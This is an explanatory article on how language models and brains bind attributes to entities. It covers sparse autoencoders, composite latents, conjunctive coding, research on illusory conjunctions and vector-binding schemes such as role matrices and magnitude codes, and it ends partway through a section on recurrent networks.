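# How language models bind attributes to entities, and what this implies for composite latents

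## Features, dictionaries and latents that stand for combinations

Binding means keeping track of which attribute belongs to which entity when there are several of each. A language model that reads "a red circle and a blue square" needs more than a record of the properties red, blue, circle and square, since a blue circle and a red square have the same four. Researchers study how models bind attributes by examining activations, the vectors of numbers that a model computes between its input and its output. They often decompose these vectors with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that rewrites each vector as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list, called the dictionary. Each entry in the dictionary is a latent. Some latents stand for a single property, such as red, while composite latents fire for a combination, such as "red circle", and have one direction for the whole.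 Much of the literature treats composite latents as errors of the method, but whether they are errors depends on how the model itself stores combinations.

### The residual stream and attention

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes one vector for each. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how the model builds this vector. It starts as an embedding, a learned vector for the token by itself. Each layer reads the current vector through a linear map, computes something from it, and adds the result back in. At any depth, the vector is therefore the sum of the original embedding and everything earlier layers have added. This sum, called the residual stream, has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large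 ones, and whatever a layer adds to it stays until a later layer cancels it.

Attention heads are the components that move information between tokens. For a token $i$ with residual vector $x_i$, a head computes a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$. It takes the dot product of token $i$'s query with the keys of that token and the ones before it, and a softmax turns these scores into weights $A_{ij}$ that add up to one. The head then adds

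$$W_O \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$$

to the residual stream at token $i$. A key that matches the query well gets a large weight, so the head copies mostly from the matching token. Queries and keys settle where the head reads from; values settle what it copies. In "a red circle", a head could carry the colour from the token "red" to the token "circle", and the vector at "circle" would then hold both properties.

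### Features as directions, and superposition

Most work on dictionaries starts from the linear representation hypothesis: a model represents a property by a direction in its activation space, and represents several properties at once by adding their directions. A property that the model represents in this way is a feature. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, write an activation vector as

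$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{m} a_i v_i$$

where $v_i$ is a unit vector for feature $i$ and $a_i$ is the strength with which that feature is present. If the directions are nearly orthogonal, the inner product of $x$ with $v_i$ gives back roughly $a_i$. Word embeddings supply the best-known illustration, in which the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", comes out close to "queen". The formula describes an unordered set, so a sum over two objects contains both colours and both shapes with no record of the pairs.

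A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at exact right angles, and a language model plausibly represents far more properties than that. The superposition hypothesis is that the model stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are only almost orthogonal. Each active feature then also produces a faint signal for others, but this interference does little harm if most features are absent most of the time. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition*. When five features were all common, a network with two dimensions stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were rare enough, such networks stored extra ones with some overlap. The researchers caution that it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks, though superposition has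 since become the usual reason for not interpreting a model neuron by neuron.

### The sparse autoencoder

If activations are sums of a few directions out of many, one can try to recover the directions from a large sample of activations. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) was an early attempt to do this for language models. In the baseline form that *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) sets out, an encoder computes the latents' activation values and a decoder rebuilds the vector from them:

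$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{enc}(x - b_{dec}) + b_{enc}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\, f(x) + b_{dec}$$

The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero, so a latent is either off or positively active. Column $j$ of $W_{dec}$ is the direction of latent $j$. There are usually many more latents than dimensions. Training minimises the average of a two-part loss, which *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) gives as

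$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|f(x)\|_1$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error, and the right-hand term is the sparsity penalty. The L1 norm adds up the activation values of all latents, and the coefficient $\lambda$ sets the weight of that total relative to the reconstruction error. Researchers commonly fix the decoder's columns at length one, because otherwise training could lower the penalty just by shrinking the activation values and lengthening the columns. Other designs replace the penalty with a hard limit. A TopK autoencoder, as *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) explains, keeps only the $k$ largest activation values for each input.

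The loss has one term for reconstruction error and another for how many latents are active or how strongly. Neither term measures whether the latents match the features that the model uses, but researchers hope that the latents that minimize the loss will match them.

### Eight latents or fifteen

Coloured shapes are a convenient test of that hope. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, took the example from a 1989 paper by Thorpe on neural codes, and several later writers have reused it. Each object has one of five colours (white, red, green, blue, black) and one of three shapes (circle, triangle, square), and only one object is in view at a time. A factored dictionary has eight latents, one for each colour and each shape, and two of them fire for any object. A composite dictionary has fifteen latents, one for each pair of colour and shape, and only one fires.

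Suppose the model itself is purely additive, with orthogonal unit directions for red and circle, each present at strength 1. The factored dictionary rebuilds a red circle with two activation values of 1, for an L1 penalty of 2. The composite dictionary uses one latent that points halfway between the two directions, with an activation value of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. Both reconstructions are exact, and the composite one is about 29 per cent cheaper. Under a TopK limit it takes up one slot instead of two. What it costs is width, and that cost grows quickly with the number of properties:

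| Possible objects | Factored: latents (active) | Composite: latents (active) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 colours × 2 shapes | 4 (2) | 4 (1) |
| 5 colours × 3 shapes | 8 (2) | 15 (1) |
| 5 colours × 3 shapes × 4 sizes | 12 (3) | 60 (1) |

Sparsity therefore favours composites whenever properties co-occur and the dictionary has spare latents. Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, argued that it can favour them even without spare latents. In his example, a dictionary has three latents for three features. Two of the features are common and often occur together, and the third is rare. The dictionary may use its third latent for the common pair and leave out the rare feature, if the reduction in the sparsity penalty outweighs the occasional bad reconstruction. Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, tested this on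 networks whose true features they knew, and found that the autoencoders learned composed pairs.

Their networks compressed two sets of two features (like two colours and two shapes) into two dimensions. Each input had one feature from each set, and all four pairs were equally likely. In the first experiment, the strengths of the two features in an input always rose and fell together, and only one of five autoencoders found even a single true feature. This result is weak. A reader objected in the comments on the post that such data contain only the pairs, and one of the team agreed that the true features there were not the ones they had claimed.

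In the second experiment the strengths varied independently, and composite latents almost always appeared because their average sparsity penalty was slightly lower. The networks placed the two colours at opposite ends of one axis and the two shapes at opposite ends of another, so the data filled a square, with the composite latents along its diagonals. The penalty for a point with strengths $a$ and $b$ is $a + b$ with latents along the axes and $\sqrt{2}\max(a,b)$ with latents along the diagonals. For strengths drawn evenly between 0 and 1, the averages are 1 and about 0.94.

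Anders and colleagues also tried data in which three out of four inputs contained a single feature. Autoencoders found the true features more often, but still not reliably. By the same arithmetic, the true directions should now have the lower penalty (about 0.63 against 0.77), which suggests that something besides the penalty, perhaps the difficulty of training, also affected the results. Two sets of two is an unusual case because composites need no extra latents there (see the table's top row). Anders and colleagues expected autoencoders to recover the true features once the sets grew large and each pair became rare.

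Composite latents can also form when one feature implies another. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) gave an autoencoder four latents for four orthogonal features. It recovered all four perfectly when they fired independently. When one feature could fire only alongside another, the latent for the dependent feature learned the sum of both directions, and the latent for the broader feature stopped firing in those cases. They found the same pattern in every language-model SAE they tested. For example, a latent for "starts with S" failed to fire on the word "short", where a latent for that word carried the information about the letter instead.

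Chanin and colleagues concluded that changing an autoencoder's size or sparsity would not fix this. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, are more hopeful about size, provided that enough latents can fire at once. They compare a composite to the word "sidewalktree", coined by someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day. The word works well until that person has to describe a tree on its own. Their theory predicts that small dictionaries will contain such mixtures and that large ones will separate them, if the parts appear separately often enough in the data. In one series of dictionaries, the one with 512 latents had a latent for words beginning with "a". The one with 2,048 had latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" that each mixed in the "a" direction, but none that fired for all words beginning with "a". The one with 131,072 had the general latent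 again, along with separate latents for the two-letter beginnings. Peng and colleagues studied embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, and they leave residual streams to future work.

### What "red circle" can refer to

In all of these toy experiments, the experimenters assume that the separate properties are the real features, because they built the data that way. In a language model, nobody knows beforehand whether this is true, and it is easy to confuse four different things.

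Co-occurrence is a property of data, independent of any model trained on it. For example, if most of the circles mentioned in a collection of texts are red, then red and circle co-occur in that collection.

A composite latent is an entry in an autoencoder's dictionary. Researchers at Anthropic found one that fires on "the" in mathematical prose. Wider dictionaries had narrower versions, such as "the" in writing about topology and abstract algebra. The researchers suggested that the model's own features might be finer still. Till instead interpreted these latents as sums of a direction for "the" and a direction for the topic, which the autoencoder had merged to reduce its sparsity penalty. A list of the texts on which a latent fires cannot show which interpretation is right, because both predict the same list.

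A conjunctive feature is a direction in the model, in addition to those for individual properties, that is present only when several properties belong to the same thing. If $r$ stands for red and $c$ for circle, an additive model represents a red circle as $r + c$. A model with a conjunctive feature represents it as $r + c + u$, where $u$ is absent for red squares and blue circles. Researchers can look for $u$ by subtracting the best additive prediction from the representation and examining the remainder, called the interaction term. Decoding colour with a linear classifier can't replace this test because, as Olah points out, such a classifier could detect "red" even in a code that had one unit for each colour-shape pair and no unit for red.

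A model has to bind attributes to entities in each particular text. "A red circle and a blue square" and "a blue circle and a red square" contain the same properties, so a model can identify the circle's colour only if it has kept track of which colour goes with which shape. Conjunctive features would be one way to do this. Other ways include binding identifiers, which are vectors that mark an entity and its attribute as belonging together without specifying what either is. A model may therefore bind "red" to "circle" without having a direction for "red circle", and a dictionary may have a latent for "red circle" even though the model has only the separate directions $r$ and $c$.

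The usual explanation attributes composite latents to co-occurrence and the sparsity penalty, which makes them look like a fault to remove. *MetaSAEs* (2026), for instance, adds another penalty to training to make latents more "atomic". This is the right aim for a model that only adds up separate properties. But the toy networks described one object at a time, so they never needed to bind properties to objects. Even in the theory of Peng and colleagues, if a model did reserve a direction for red circles, that direction would count as another atom, and a dictionary of eight latents would leave it out. If language models must bind, some composite latents may therefore be correct.

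## The binding problem and conjunctive coding

Psychologists and neuroscientists studied binding in the brain decades before anyone looked for it in language models. They proposed several ways the brain might keep track of which colour goes with which shape. In one of them, conjunctive coding, a combination such as "red circle" has its own neuron, much as it has its own latent in a composite dictionary.

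### Two objects and four units

Suppose a visual system has one unit each for red, blue, circle and square, and each unit switches on when its property is anywhere in view. A red circle beside a blue square switches on all four, and so does a red square beside a blue circle, so the units cannot tell the scenes apart. Making the units count objects doesn't help, because each scene has one of everything. If each object contributes the sum of its two properties, the totals are equal:

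$$(r + c) + (b + s) = (r + s) + (b + c)$$

A single object leaves no ambiguity about which colour goes with which shape. With three objects, three colours can be paired with three shapes in six ways, and with four objects there are 24 ways, but for a given set of colours and shapes every pairing produces the same response.

Separate units for colour and shape still have important advantages. As *Synchrony in the Eye of the Beholder* explains, a red triangle and a green triangle share the code for triangle, so a system can recognise what they have in common. It can also represent a new combination if it already knows the colour and the shape.

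Brette (*Rate vs. timing (XII) Flavors of spike-based theories (2) Binding by synchrony*) traces one line of work on binding to Christoph von der Malsburg's 1981 paper "The correlation theory of brain function". Von der Malsburg wanted to avoid theories that gave each combination of signals its own "cardinal" cell, because there are more combinations to code than neurons to code them, as Shadlen and Movshon (1999) put it in *Synchrony Unbound*. In psychology, Treisman and Gelade (1980, *A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention*) proposed that people must attend to objects one at a time whenever identifying them requires a combination of separable features.

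### Illusory conjunctions

If the visual system registers colours and shapes separately, people who can't attend to each object should sometimes pair the colour of one object with the shape of another. Treisman and Hilary Schmidt's *Illusory Conjunctions in the Perception of Objects* (1982) tested this prediction in a set of experiments, one of which Treisman describes in *Visual Coding of Features and Objects*. Viewers saw coloured letters and two digits for about 200 milliseconds. They had to report the digits first, which kept them from concentrating on the letters, and then any letters they had seen, with their colours. On about one trial in three, they reported a letter in the colour of a different letter. These errors, called illusory conjunctions, were nearly as common as correct pairings.

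Some of those errors could be guesses, so Treisman and Schmidt needed a baseline. *Intrusions into the shadow of attention* (Henderson and McClelland, 2020) describes their fourth experiment, in which four shapes appeared between two black digits. Each shape had its own colour and could be a circle or triangle, filled or hollow, large or small. After the display, a cue marked where one shape had been, and viewers named the digits and then described that shape. Naming a property of one of the other three shapes counted as a conjunction error, and naming a property that appeared nowhere in the display counted as a feature error. Viewers made more conjunction errors than feature errors, whereas someone merely guessing would have no reason to favour properties that were present. The difference disappeared in the fifth experiment, where viewers had no digits to report.

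Treisman found no sign that similar objects exchanged properties more readily. Viewers were as likely to give a large triangle the blue of a small outline circle as the blue of another large triangle. In later work, people also wrongly combined parts of shapes. Those looking for a dollar sign often reported one when the display held only the letter S and some diagonal lines, and they made this mistake just as often when the lines were the sides of triangles.

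The one-in-three figure is not a general error rate for vision. *Demystifying visual awareness* points out that the experimenters adjusted the display time to set the difficulty. With an easier task people would make no errors, and with a harder one they would only guess. The role of attention is also disputed. Navon and Ehrlich (1995), in *Illusory conjunctions*, objected that Treisman and Schmidt's comparison changed several things besides attention, including how long people saw the display, how sure they were of where to look, and how soon they could report.

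Henderson and McClelland think that the literature has mixed up two kinds of error. Most studies placed the objects close together, where neighbouring shapes interfere with each other's perception even when viewers have plenty of time. This effect, called crowding, could explain those results without any special difficulty in binding. With objects far apart, they failed several times to produce the errors, then succeeded by replicating a 1989 experiment exactly. The errors then depended on where the target letter stood relative to the nearest digit, and hardly at all on where the other letter was. This doesn't fit the idea that colours and shapes mix freely within a spotlight of attention. When people named the letter before the digits, the errors became less frequent but did not vanish, so failing memory is not the whole explanation.

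Despite these disputes, colours and shapes do separate under some conditions. If vision consisted only of units for complete coloured shapes, it would be hard to explain how a green X and a red T could produce a green T.

### What it costs to give every combination a unit

Conjunctive coding removes the ambiguity directly. A unit for "red circle" is on in one of the two scenes and off in the other. The difficulty is the number of units. Take objects with four properties, such as colour, shape, size and orientation, and let each property have ten possible values. Separate coding needs 40 units. A unit for every complete object would mean $10^4$, or 10,000. Between these extremes are partial conjunctions, in which each unit stands for a combination of only some of the properties. With $n$ properties of $v$ values each, the number of units for combinations of $k$ properties is

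$$\binom{n}{k} v^k$$

| Each unit stands for | Units needed | Active for one object |
|---|---|---|
| One property | 40 | 4 |
| A pair of properties | 600 | 6 |
| Three properties | 4,000 | 4 |
| All four properties | 10,000 | 1 |

Pairs are the cheapest partial conjunctions, and they grow slowly: a fifth property would raise the 600 to 1,000 and the 10,000 to 100,000. They are enough to tell a red circle and a blue square from a red square and a blue circle. With more objects in view they can fail. Let the digits of a three-digit code stand for colour (0 red, 1 blue), shape (0 circle, 1 square) and size (0 small, 1 large), and compare these two scenes:

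| Scene A | Scene B |
|---|---|
| 000: small red circle | 111: large blue square |
| 011: large red square | 100: small blue circle |
| 101: large blue circle | 010: small red square |
| 110: small blue square | 001: large red circle |

The two scenes have no objects in common, but each contains all twelve pairs of properties exactly once, including one red circle, one large square and one small blue object. Pair units therefore respond identically to both scenes, and only a unit that combines all three properties can distinguish them.

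If the units count how often each pair occurs, two scenes can be confused in this way only if each has at least four objects. After removing the objects the scenes share, we can pick a property in which the remaining ones differ, such as colour. Among these remaining objects, the two scenes must have the same number of red circles, red squares, small red things and large red things. Because the scenes no longer share any objects, this requires at least two red objects in each, and the same goes for the blue ones.

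Units that register only whether a pair of features is present are more prone to false detections. For example, a small blue square, a large blue circle and a large red square together contain the pairs "blue square", "large blue" and "large square". A detector that looks for those three pairs would report a large blue square when there is none.

The number of higher-order units a system needs therefore depends on how crowded its scenes are and which objects it has to tell apart. *Minimizing Binding Errors Using Learned Conjunctive Features* (Mel and Fiser, 2000) applies this idea in a learning algorithm that builds a code by repeatedly adding the conjunctive features most likely to distinguish objects from the clutter around them. The resulting codes were compact and consisted mostly of low-order conjunctions.

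A single unit can stand for several combinations. O'Reilly and Busby, in *Generalizable Relational Binding from Coarse-coded Distributed Representations*, give an example with three colours and three shapes. There are 18 possible displays of two objects that differ in both colour and shape. With one unit for each colour and one for each shape, these displays fall into nine pairs, and both displays in a pair activate the same units. Adding one unit that fires for a red circle, a green square or a blue triangle distinguishes the two displays in every pair. It would not be enough for three objects, since one on-off unit can't distinguish the six ways of matching three colours with three shapes. O'Reilly and Busby note that a more realistic system would have many such units with overlapping preferences.

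They also trained a network to see whether it would learn such a code by itself. The network was shown two objects on a grid of 16 positions and answered questions about what was where and how the objects were related. It had 200 hidden units for 62,400 possible displays. After training on about a quarter of the displays, it was right roughly 95 per cent of the time about familiar objects in new places. When neither object had appeared in training, errors levelled off at about 15 per cent. This is good evidence that conjunctive units need not prevent generalisation, although the network had an advantage over the four-unit system because its input already had separate units for each position.

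Many of the hidden units responded to low-order combinations of object, position and relation. Others responded to position regardless of the object, or to an object's features regardless of position. An accurate inventory of this network, which had to bind, would therefore include both separate properties and combinations.

### Thorpe's four codes

The number of units is also a poor guide to what a code represents. The coloured shapes in the previous section come from a 1989 paper by Thorpe, which describes four codes for them. Olah reinterprets these codes and asks what a later neuron could select linearly from each, that is, by taking a weighted sum of the units and firing if it exceeds a threshold.

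A "local" code has one neuron for each of the fifteen combinations, like a composite dictionary. A later neuron can select any set of objects, for example by firing for black circles and white triangles but not for black triangles or white circles. The code can also represent several objects at once without confusion.

A "semi-local" code has one neuron for each of the eight properties, like a factored dictionary. A later neuron can easily select green things or squares, but it can't select only black circles and white triangles, for the same reason the two scenes were ambiguous. The total inputs for a black circle and a white triangle add up to the same four weights as those for a black triangle and a white circle. If the first two totals both exceed the threshold, the other two can't both fall short of it.

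A later neuron can still pick out a single combination from the semi-local code. If it gives the red and circle neurons a weight of 1 each and has a threshold of 1.5, it fires only when both are on. This reliably detects red circles when only one object is in view, but the neuron also fires for a red square next to a blue circle. Combining separate properties into a conjunction therefore works only if the system does it while it still represents the objects separately.

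Thorpe's "highly distributed" code needs four neurons, since four on-off units have 16 patterns, enough for fifteen objects. Olah emphasises that its features are still combinations of colour and shape, as in the local code, but each is represented by a pattern of activity instead of a single neuron. A later neuron can't select most colours or shapes linearly. Two objects at once can also be ambiguous, because if one has the pattern 0011 and the other 0101, together they switch on 0111, which may be the pattern for a third.

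The remaining code, "semi-distributed", has separate features for colour and shape but spreads each over several neurons. For example, neurons A and B together might represent green, while D and E together represent square. Individual neurons then respond to several colours or several shapes, and Olah finds it more natural to treat directions, rather than neurons, as the features.

Thorpe's names suggest a scale from local to distributed, whereas Olah distinguishes two strategies, composition and superposition. Composition represents an object by several features that can combine freely, as the semi-local code does. The highly distributed code uses superposition. The two strategies compete for the same space. Four on-off neurons can represent four features that occur in any combination, or up to 16 items that occur one at a time, but not 16 features in any combination. Because most features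 are absent most of the time, a network can do some of both. A model could thus represent combinations explicitly without having a neuron for each, so conjunctive coding may need fewer neurons than the count of 10,000 suggests, provided that few of the combinations are present together.

### Marking objects by time

Von der Malsburg's solution used spike timing instead of extra neurons. A neuron's firing rate would indicate how strongly its property was present, and the timing of its spikes would indicate which object the property belonged to. The neurons for red and circle would fire within a few milliseconds of each other, and those for blue and square would fire together at another moment. Since a neuron could join different groups at different times, a limited number of neurons could mark arbitrarily many combinations. The timing works as a tag that, like binding identifiers in language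 models, carries no information about colour or shape.

Experimenters, notably in Wolf Singer's laboratory, did find neurons in the visual cortex that fired in synchrony, and the synchrony changed with features of the stimulus that bear on binding. Shadlen and Movshon regard this evidence as largely indirect. They also have objections to the idea itself. Synchrony could announce that red and circle belong together, but it doesn't explain how the brain worked that out. (The same complaint applies to conjunctive units, since something must ensure that a red-circle unit responds only when both properties come from the same object.)

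Another objection concerns how the brain would read the tag. A neuron that responds when the red and circle neurons fire together is in effect a red-circle neuron, which the theory was supposed to make unnecessary. A possible reply is that the tag influences whole populations of neurons and needs no dedicated reader. Shadlen and Movshon answer that those populations would then lack the tags that the next stage needs.

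Shadlen and Movshon also worry about spikes coinciding by chance. Suppose a neuron has ten inputs, each firing at random ten times a second. Four spikes will arrive within 5 milliseconds of each other by chance about once a second, which is rare enough for such a group to be meaningful. But they estimate that a real cortical neuron receives several hundred excitatory spikes for each one it emits, so practically every spike coincides with others. A much narrower time window would reduce the coincidences, but they know of no evidence that cortical neurons can respond so selectively.

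Roelfsema (2023) continues the debate by comparing synchrony with a different signal, a raised firing rate that spreads through the representation of an object until the viewer attends to the whole object. In this second account, attention binds the object's features.

### One location at a time

Treisman's theory already used attention to bind properties to objects. She proposed separate maps for colours, orientations and other properties, all connected to a master map of locations. Attention selects a place on the master map and retrieves whatever properties are present there. If only one object is at that place, its properties can't get mixed up with those of another. This avoids the extra neurons that conjunctive coding needs, but it takes more time.

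Treisman and Gelade measured that time with a search task. When people looked for a green T among green Xs and brown Ts, each extra letter added about 67 milliseconds to the search if there was no target, and 29 if there was one. This is roughly what we would expect if people checked the letters one by one and stopped when they found the target, on average halfway through. When the target had a colour or shape that no other letter had, each extra letter added only about 3 milliseconds.

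In a further experiment, people named a target in a brief display and said where it had been. When they placed it far from its true position, they still named it correctly about 68 per cent of the time if it had a unique colour or shape, such as an orange letter among red and blue ones. If only the combination of colour and shape was unique, they were right 50 per cent of the time, which is chance. Apparently, people could detect a single feature without locating it, but had to locate a colour and a shape to know that they belonged together.

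Later results make strict one-at-a-time attention doubtful. Pashler (1987) concluded that people search each clump of items in parallel, then move to the next clump. Some conjunction searches also take much less than 60 milliseconds per item when the features are easy to tell apart. Treisman suggested that people can do these searches without binding features at all. For example, they could find a green item moving up and down by ignoring everything that moves sideways and looking for green among the rest.

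A more serious difficulty is that some features seem to be combined without attention. *The structure of illusory conjunctions reveals hierarchical binding of multipart objects* cites experiments in which people developed colour aftereffects that depended on the orientation of lines they had not consciously seen. Their visual systems must have represented colour and orientation jointly before attention was involved. Humphreys reviews such findings in *Feature confirmation in object perception* and suggests that feature integration takes several forms, rather than the single form in the original theory.

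Attention still appears to contribute to binding. Shadlen and Movshon, who reject synchrony, note that binding fails severely in Bálint's syndrome, in which people have damage to brain regions that direct visual attention. In the experiments in *Attention and feature binding in the temporal domain* (Zivony and Eimer, 2024), people looked for a target in a rapid stream of coloured characters. When they named the wrong character, they also tended to report that character's colour, as would happen if attention were engaged late and bound the features present at that moment.

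### Whether binding needs a special mechanism

Some researchers doubt that the brain faces a distinct binding problem. O'Reilly and Busby argue that the problem arises from assuming that colour and shape have entirely separate units. Without that assumption, a red triangle with a blue square produces a different pattern of activity from a red square with a blue triangle. But partial conjunctions resolve some scenes and confuse others, and confusion becomes more likely with more objects, as the arithmetic above shows. O'Reilly and Busby accept this. They do not think that low-order conjunctions are sufficient for the cortex, and they expect selective attention to help by restricting processing to one object at a time.

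Shadlen and Movshon doubt that combining colour and shape, in particular, poses much of a problem. Neurons early in the visual system respond to small regions of the visual field, so their signals already carry information about location. If the brain records something red and something horizontal at the same location, it can combine the two without a separate unit for every combination. They consider it much harder to decide which edges and surfaces, spread across a scene and partly hidden, belong to the same object.

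But "red here" is itself a combination, of a colour and a place. An early visual map is therefore a set of partial conjunctions, which is feasible because each property needs to combine only with locations, not with every other property. This works only while the locations remain separate. Neurons at later stages respond to larger regions, and when a region holds two objects, it is again ambiguous which properties belong to which object. *From Simple Receptors to Complex Multimodal Percepts* cites a report by Reynolds and Desimone that the number of wrong combinations increases exponentially with the number of objects in the region a neuron responds to.

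## Ways to bind vectors, and the dictionary each would produce

Artificial networks face the same binding problem as the visual system. If $x$ and $y$ stand for two concepts, the network needs a vector that contains both and records which is which. Researchers have proposed several formulas for such a vector, and a dictionary would find different directions for each. Wattenberg and Viégas surveyed the formulas and worked out what dictionary learning should return for some of them. They called their arguments conjectural and often used idealised settings, so their predictions still need testing on real models.

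Suppose a model has $m = 1{,}000$ concepts, each with its own unit vector $v_i$, and these vectors are nearly orthogonal. Both $x$ and $y$ are sums of a few of these vectors. Suppose we also have an ideal dictionary learner, which recovers exactly the directions whose sparse sums make up the activations. Real autoencoders are less reliable, as *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* showed, but assuming an ideal learner lets us separate the effects of the code from the faults of the autoencoder.

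| Scheme | Formula | Directions for 1,000 concepts | What records the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | $x + y$ | 1,000 | Nothing |
| Role matrices | $Ax + By$ | 2,000 | Which directions are active |
| Relative magnitude | $\alpha x + \beta y$, with $\alpha > \beta$ | 1,000 | How strongly each is active |
| Outer product, compressed | $\pi(xy^T)$ | Up to 1,000,000 | Which pair's direction is active |

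All four put the whole pair into one vector, whereas binding identifiers work across separate tokens.

### The plain sum

In a space with hundreds of dimensions, the sum of two random vectors is similar to both of them and to very little else, so a dot product with a concept's vector still shows whether that concept is present in the sum. *Holographic Reduced Representations* (Plate, 1995) compares this to recognising objects in a multiple-exposure photograph. *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (Smolensky, 1990) also uses addition, representing two propositions joined by "and" as the sum of their vectors.

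Some networks add concepts in roughly this way. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) gave an image model three generated pictures: an elephant, a pink ball, and the two together. The model's vector for the joint picture was close to the sum of its vectors for the separate ones. They report that over ten such examples the match was significantly better than a baseline, whereas adding up the pixels gave no significant match.

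However, the sum loses the order, so a duck sitting on a capybara gets the same vector as a capybara sitting on a duck. The sum also mixes up the attributes of different objects, as in the previous section. *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) calls this the "superposition catastrophe", a name that goes back to von der Malsburg.

The ideal learner would return 1,000 directions, one for each concept, and this dictionary would be completely accurate. It wouldn't show whether the duck is on top, because the model wouldn't represent that either.

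### Role matrices and echo features

One way to keep the order is to transform each vector before adding it:

$$r = Ax + By$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are fixed matrices, one for each role. If they are random rotations, the vectors $Av_1, \dots, Av_m$ and $Bv_1, \dots, Bv_m$ are all nearly orthogonal. The dot product of $r$ with $Av_i$ then gives the strength of concept $i$ in the first role, and the dot product with $Bv_i$ gives its strength in the second. If the first role is "on top", the vector $r$ for a duck on a capybara has a dot product of about 1 with $Av_{\text{duck}}$ and about 0 with $Bv_{\text{duck}}$.

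The same space now holds twice as many directions, so each reading contains more interference. A third role would need another matrix and another 1,000 directions. Versions of this method have long existed, and Wattenberg and Viégas cite *Representing Objects, Relations, and Sequences* (2015) for a closely related one.

Transformers could plausibly use role matrices because an attention head already multiplies whatever it copies by a matrix. The receiving token then holds its own content plus a transformed copy of the imported content. The match isn't exact, because attention heads use low-rank matrices, which lose some of the information, and different heads' matrices aren't guaranteed to be nearly orthogonal or far from the identity. Transformers also include nonlinear steps.

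To see what a dictionary would contain, take the simpler formula $z = x + Ay$. Suppose each of the 1,000 concepts appears in $x$ with a probability of one in 1,000, and independently in $y$ with the same probability. Then $z$ is a sparse sum of 2,000 nearly orthogonal vectors, all equally common and independent of each other. These are the same statistics as a model with 2,000 unrelated concepts would produce. The ideal learner therefore returns

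$$\{v_1, \dots, v_m, Av_1, \dots, Av_m\}$$

which contains two directions for every concept. Wattenberg and Viégas call these echo features. The dictionary itself doesn't say that $v_i$ and $Av_i$ represent the same concept, and we would need to know $A$ to pair them up.

The number of echoes grows with the number of roles. For example, a model could represent a binary tree by giving each parent the vector $M_1c_1 + M_2c_2$, where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are its children, and repeating this up to the root. This multiplies a concept at a leaf by one matrix for each level above it. A tree with three levels of branching has eight leaves, each with its own product of matrices, so the leaves alone would need 8,000 directions.

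Echo features could also make a model harder to control. Suppose a layer adds information about the previous token to each token, so that the vector $t_i$ becomes $t_i + At_{i-1}$, and let $v$ be the direction for toxic content. A linear probe is a classifier that applies a threshold to a weighted sum of an activation's entries. If researchers train one only on harmless words at the end of prompts, it may learn $Av$, which indicates that the previous word was toxic. Subtracting $Av$ from every token to make the model's output less toxic would leave $v$ in place, and the model might rely more on the toxicity of the current word. The best edit would probably subtract different amounts of $v$ and $Av$. Several studies have found that the best direction for predicting a behaviour differs from the best for changing it, and Wattenberg and Viégas suggest that echo features may be one reason.

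Wattenberg and Viégas describe echo features as a kind of false positive. This seems too harsh if the model can read the two directions separately, since "this word is toxic" and "the previous word was toxic" are different pieces of information. It would still be a mistake to treat the two latents as unrelated. Wattenberg and Viégas propose checking whether a single matrix maps many latents in a dictionary onto other latents for the same concepts. If one does, that would be strong evidence of echoes.

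Whether role matrices solve the binding problem depends on what the roles are. Suppose $A$ marks colours and $B$ marks shapes, and let $r$, $b$, $c$ and $s$ stand for red, blue, circle and square. A red circle with a blue square gives $Ar + Bc + Ab + Bs$, and so does a red square with a blue circle. Smolensky found the same problem with strings of letters. If the roles are "first letter" and "second letter", storing "ab" and "cd" together gives the same vector as storing "ad" and "cb".

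The ambiguity disappears if each role corresponds to an object. Let $A$ mark everything about one object and $B$ everything about the other. The two scenes are then $A(r + c) + B(b + s)$ and $A(r + s) + B(b + c)$, which differ by $(A - B)(c - s)$. The ideal dictionary for this code has separate latents for "red, object one" and "circle, object one", and none for "red circle". A model can therefore bind colours to shapes using only sums, without any conjunctive features.

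### Order by relative magnitude

Another possibility is to use the same directions for both roles but add them at different strengths:

$$r = \alpha x + \beta y, \qquad \alpha > \beta$$

With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the vector for a duck on a capybara has "duck" at full strength and "capybara" at half strength. We can read the order by taking the dot product with each concept and comparing the results. The same method can bind attributes to objects. In $(r + c) + 0.5(b + s)$, red has the same strength as circle, and blue has the same strength as square. In $(r + s) + 0.5(b + c)$, red instead matches square. This only works if strength doesn't also represent something else. If a colour could be faint or vivid, a faint colour on one object might look like a vivid colour on the other.

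Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, found a magnitude code in trained networks. They trained gated recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time and store it in a single vector, to repeat random sequences of up to nine tokens drawn from 30 symbols. They then edited the vector to swap tokens and checked whether the network repeated the altered sequence.

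They tried three kinds of edit, each based on a different assumption about how the network stored the sequence. The first was that every position had its own linear subspace, a set of directions reserved for it. The second was that each pair of neighbouring tokens had its own subspace. The third was that all positions used the same directions at different scales. To swap one token for another under the third assumption, they subtracted the old token's learned vector and added the new one's, both multiplied by a scale for that position.

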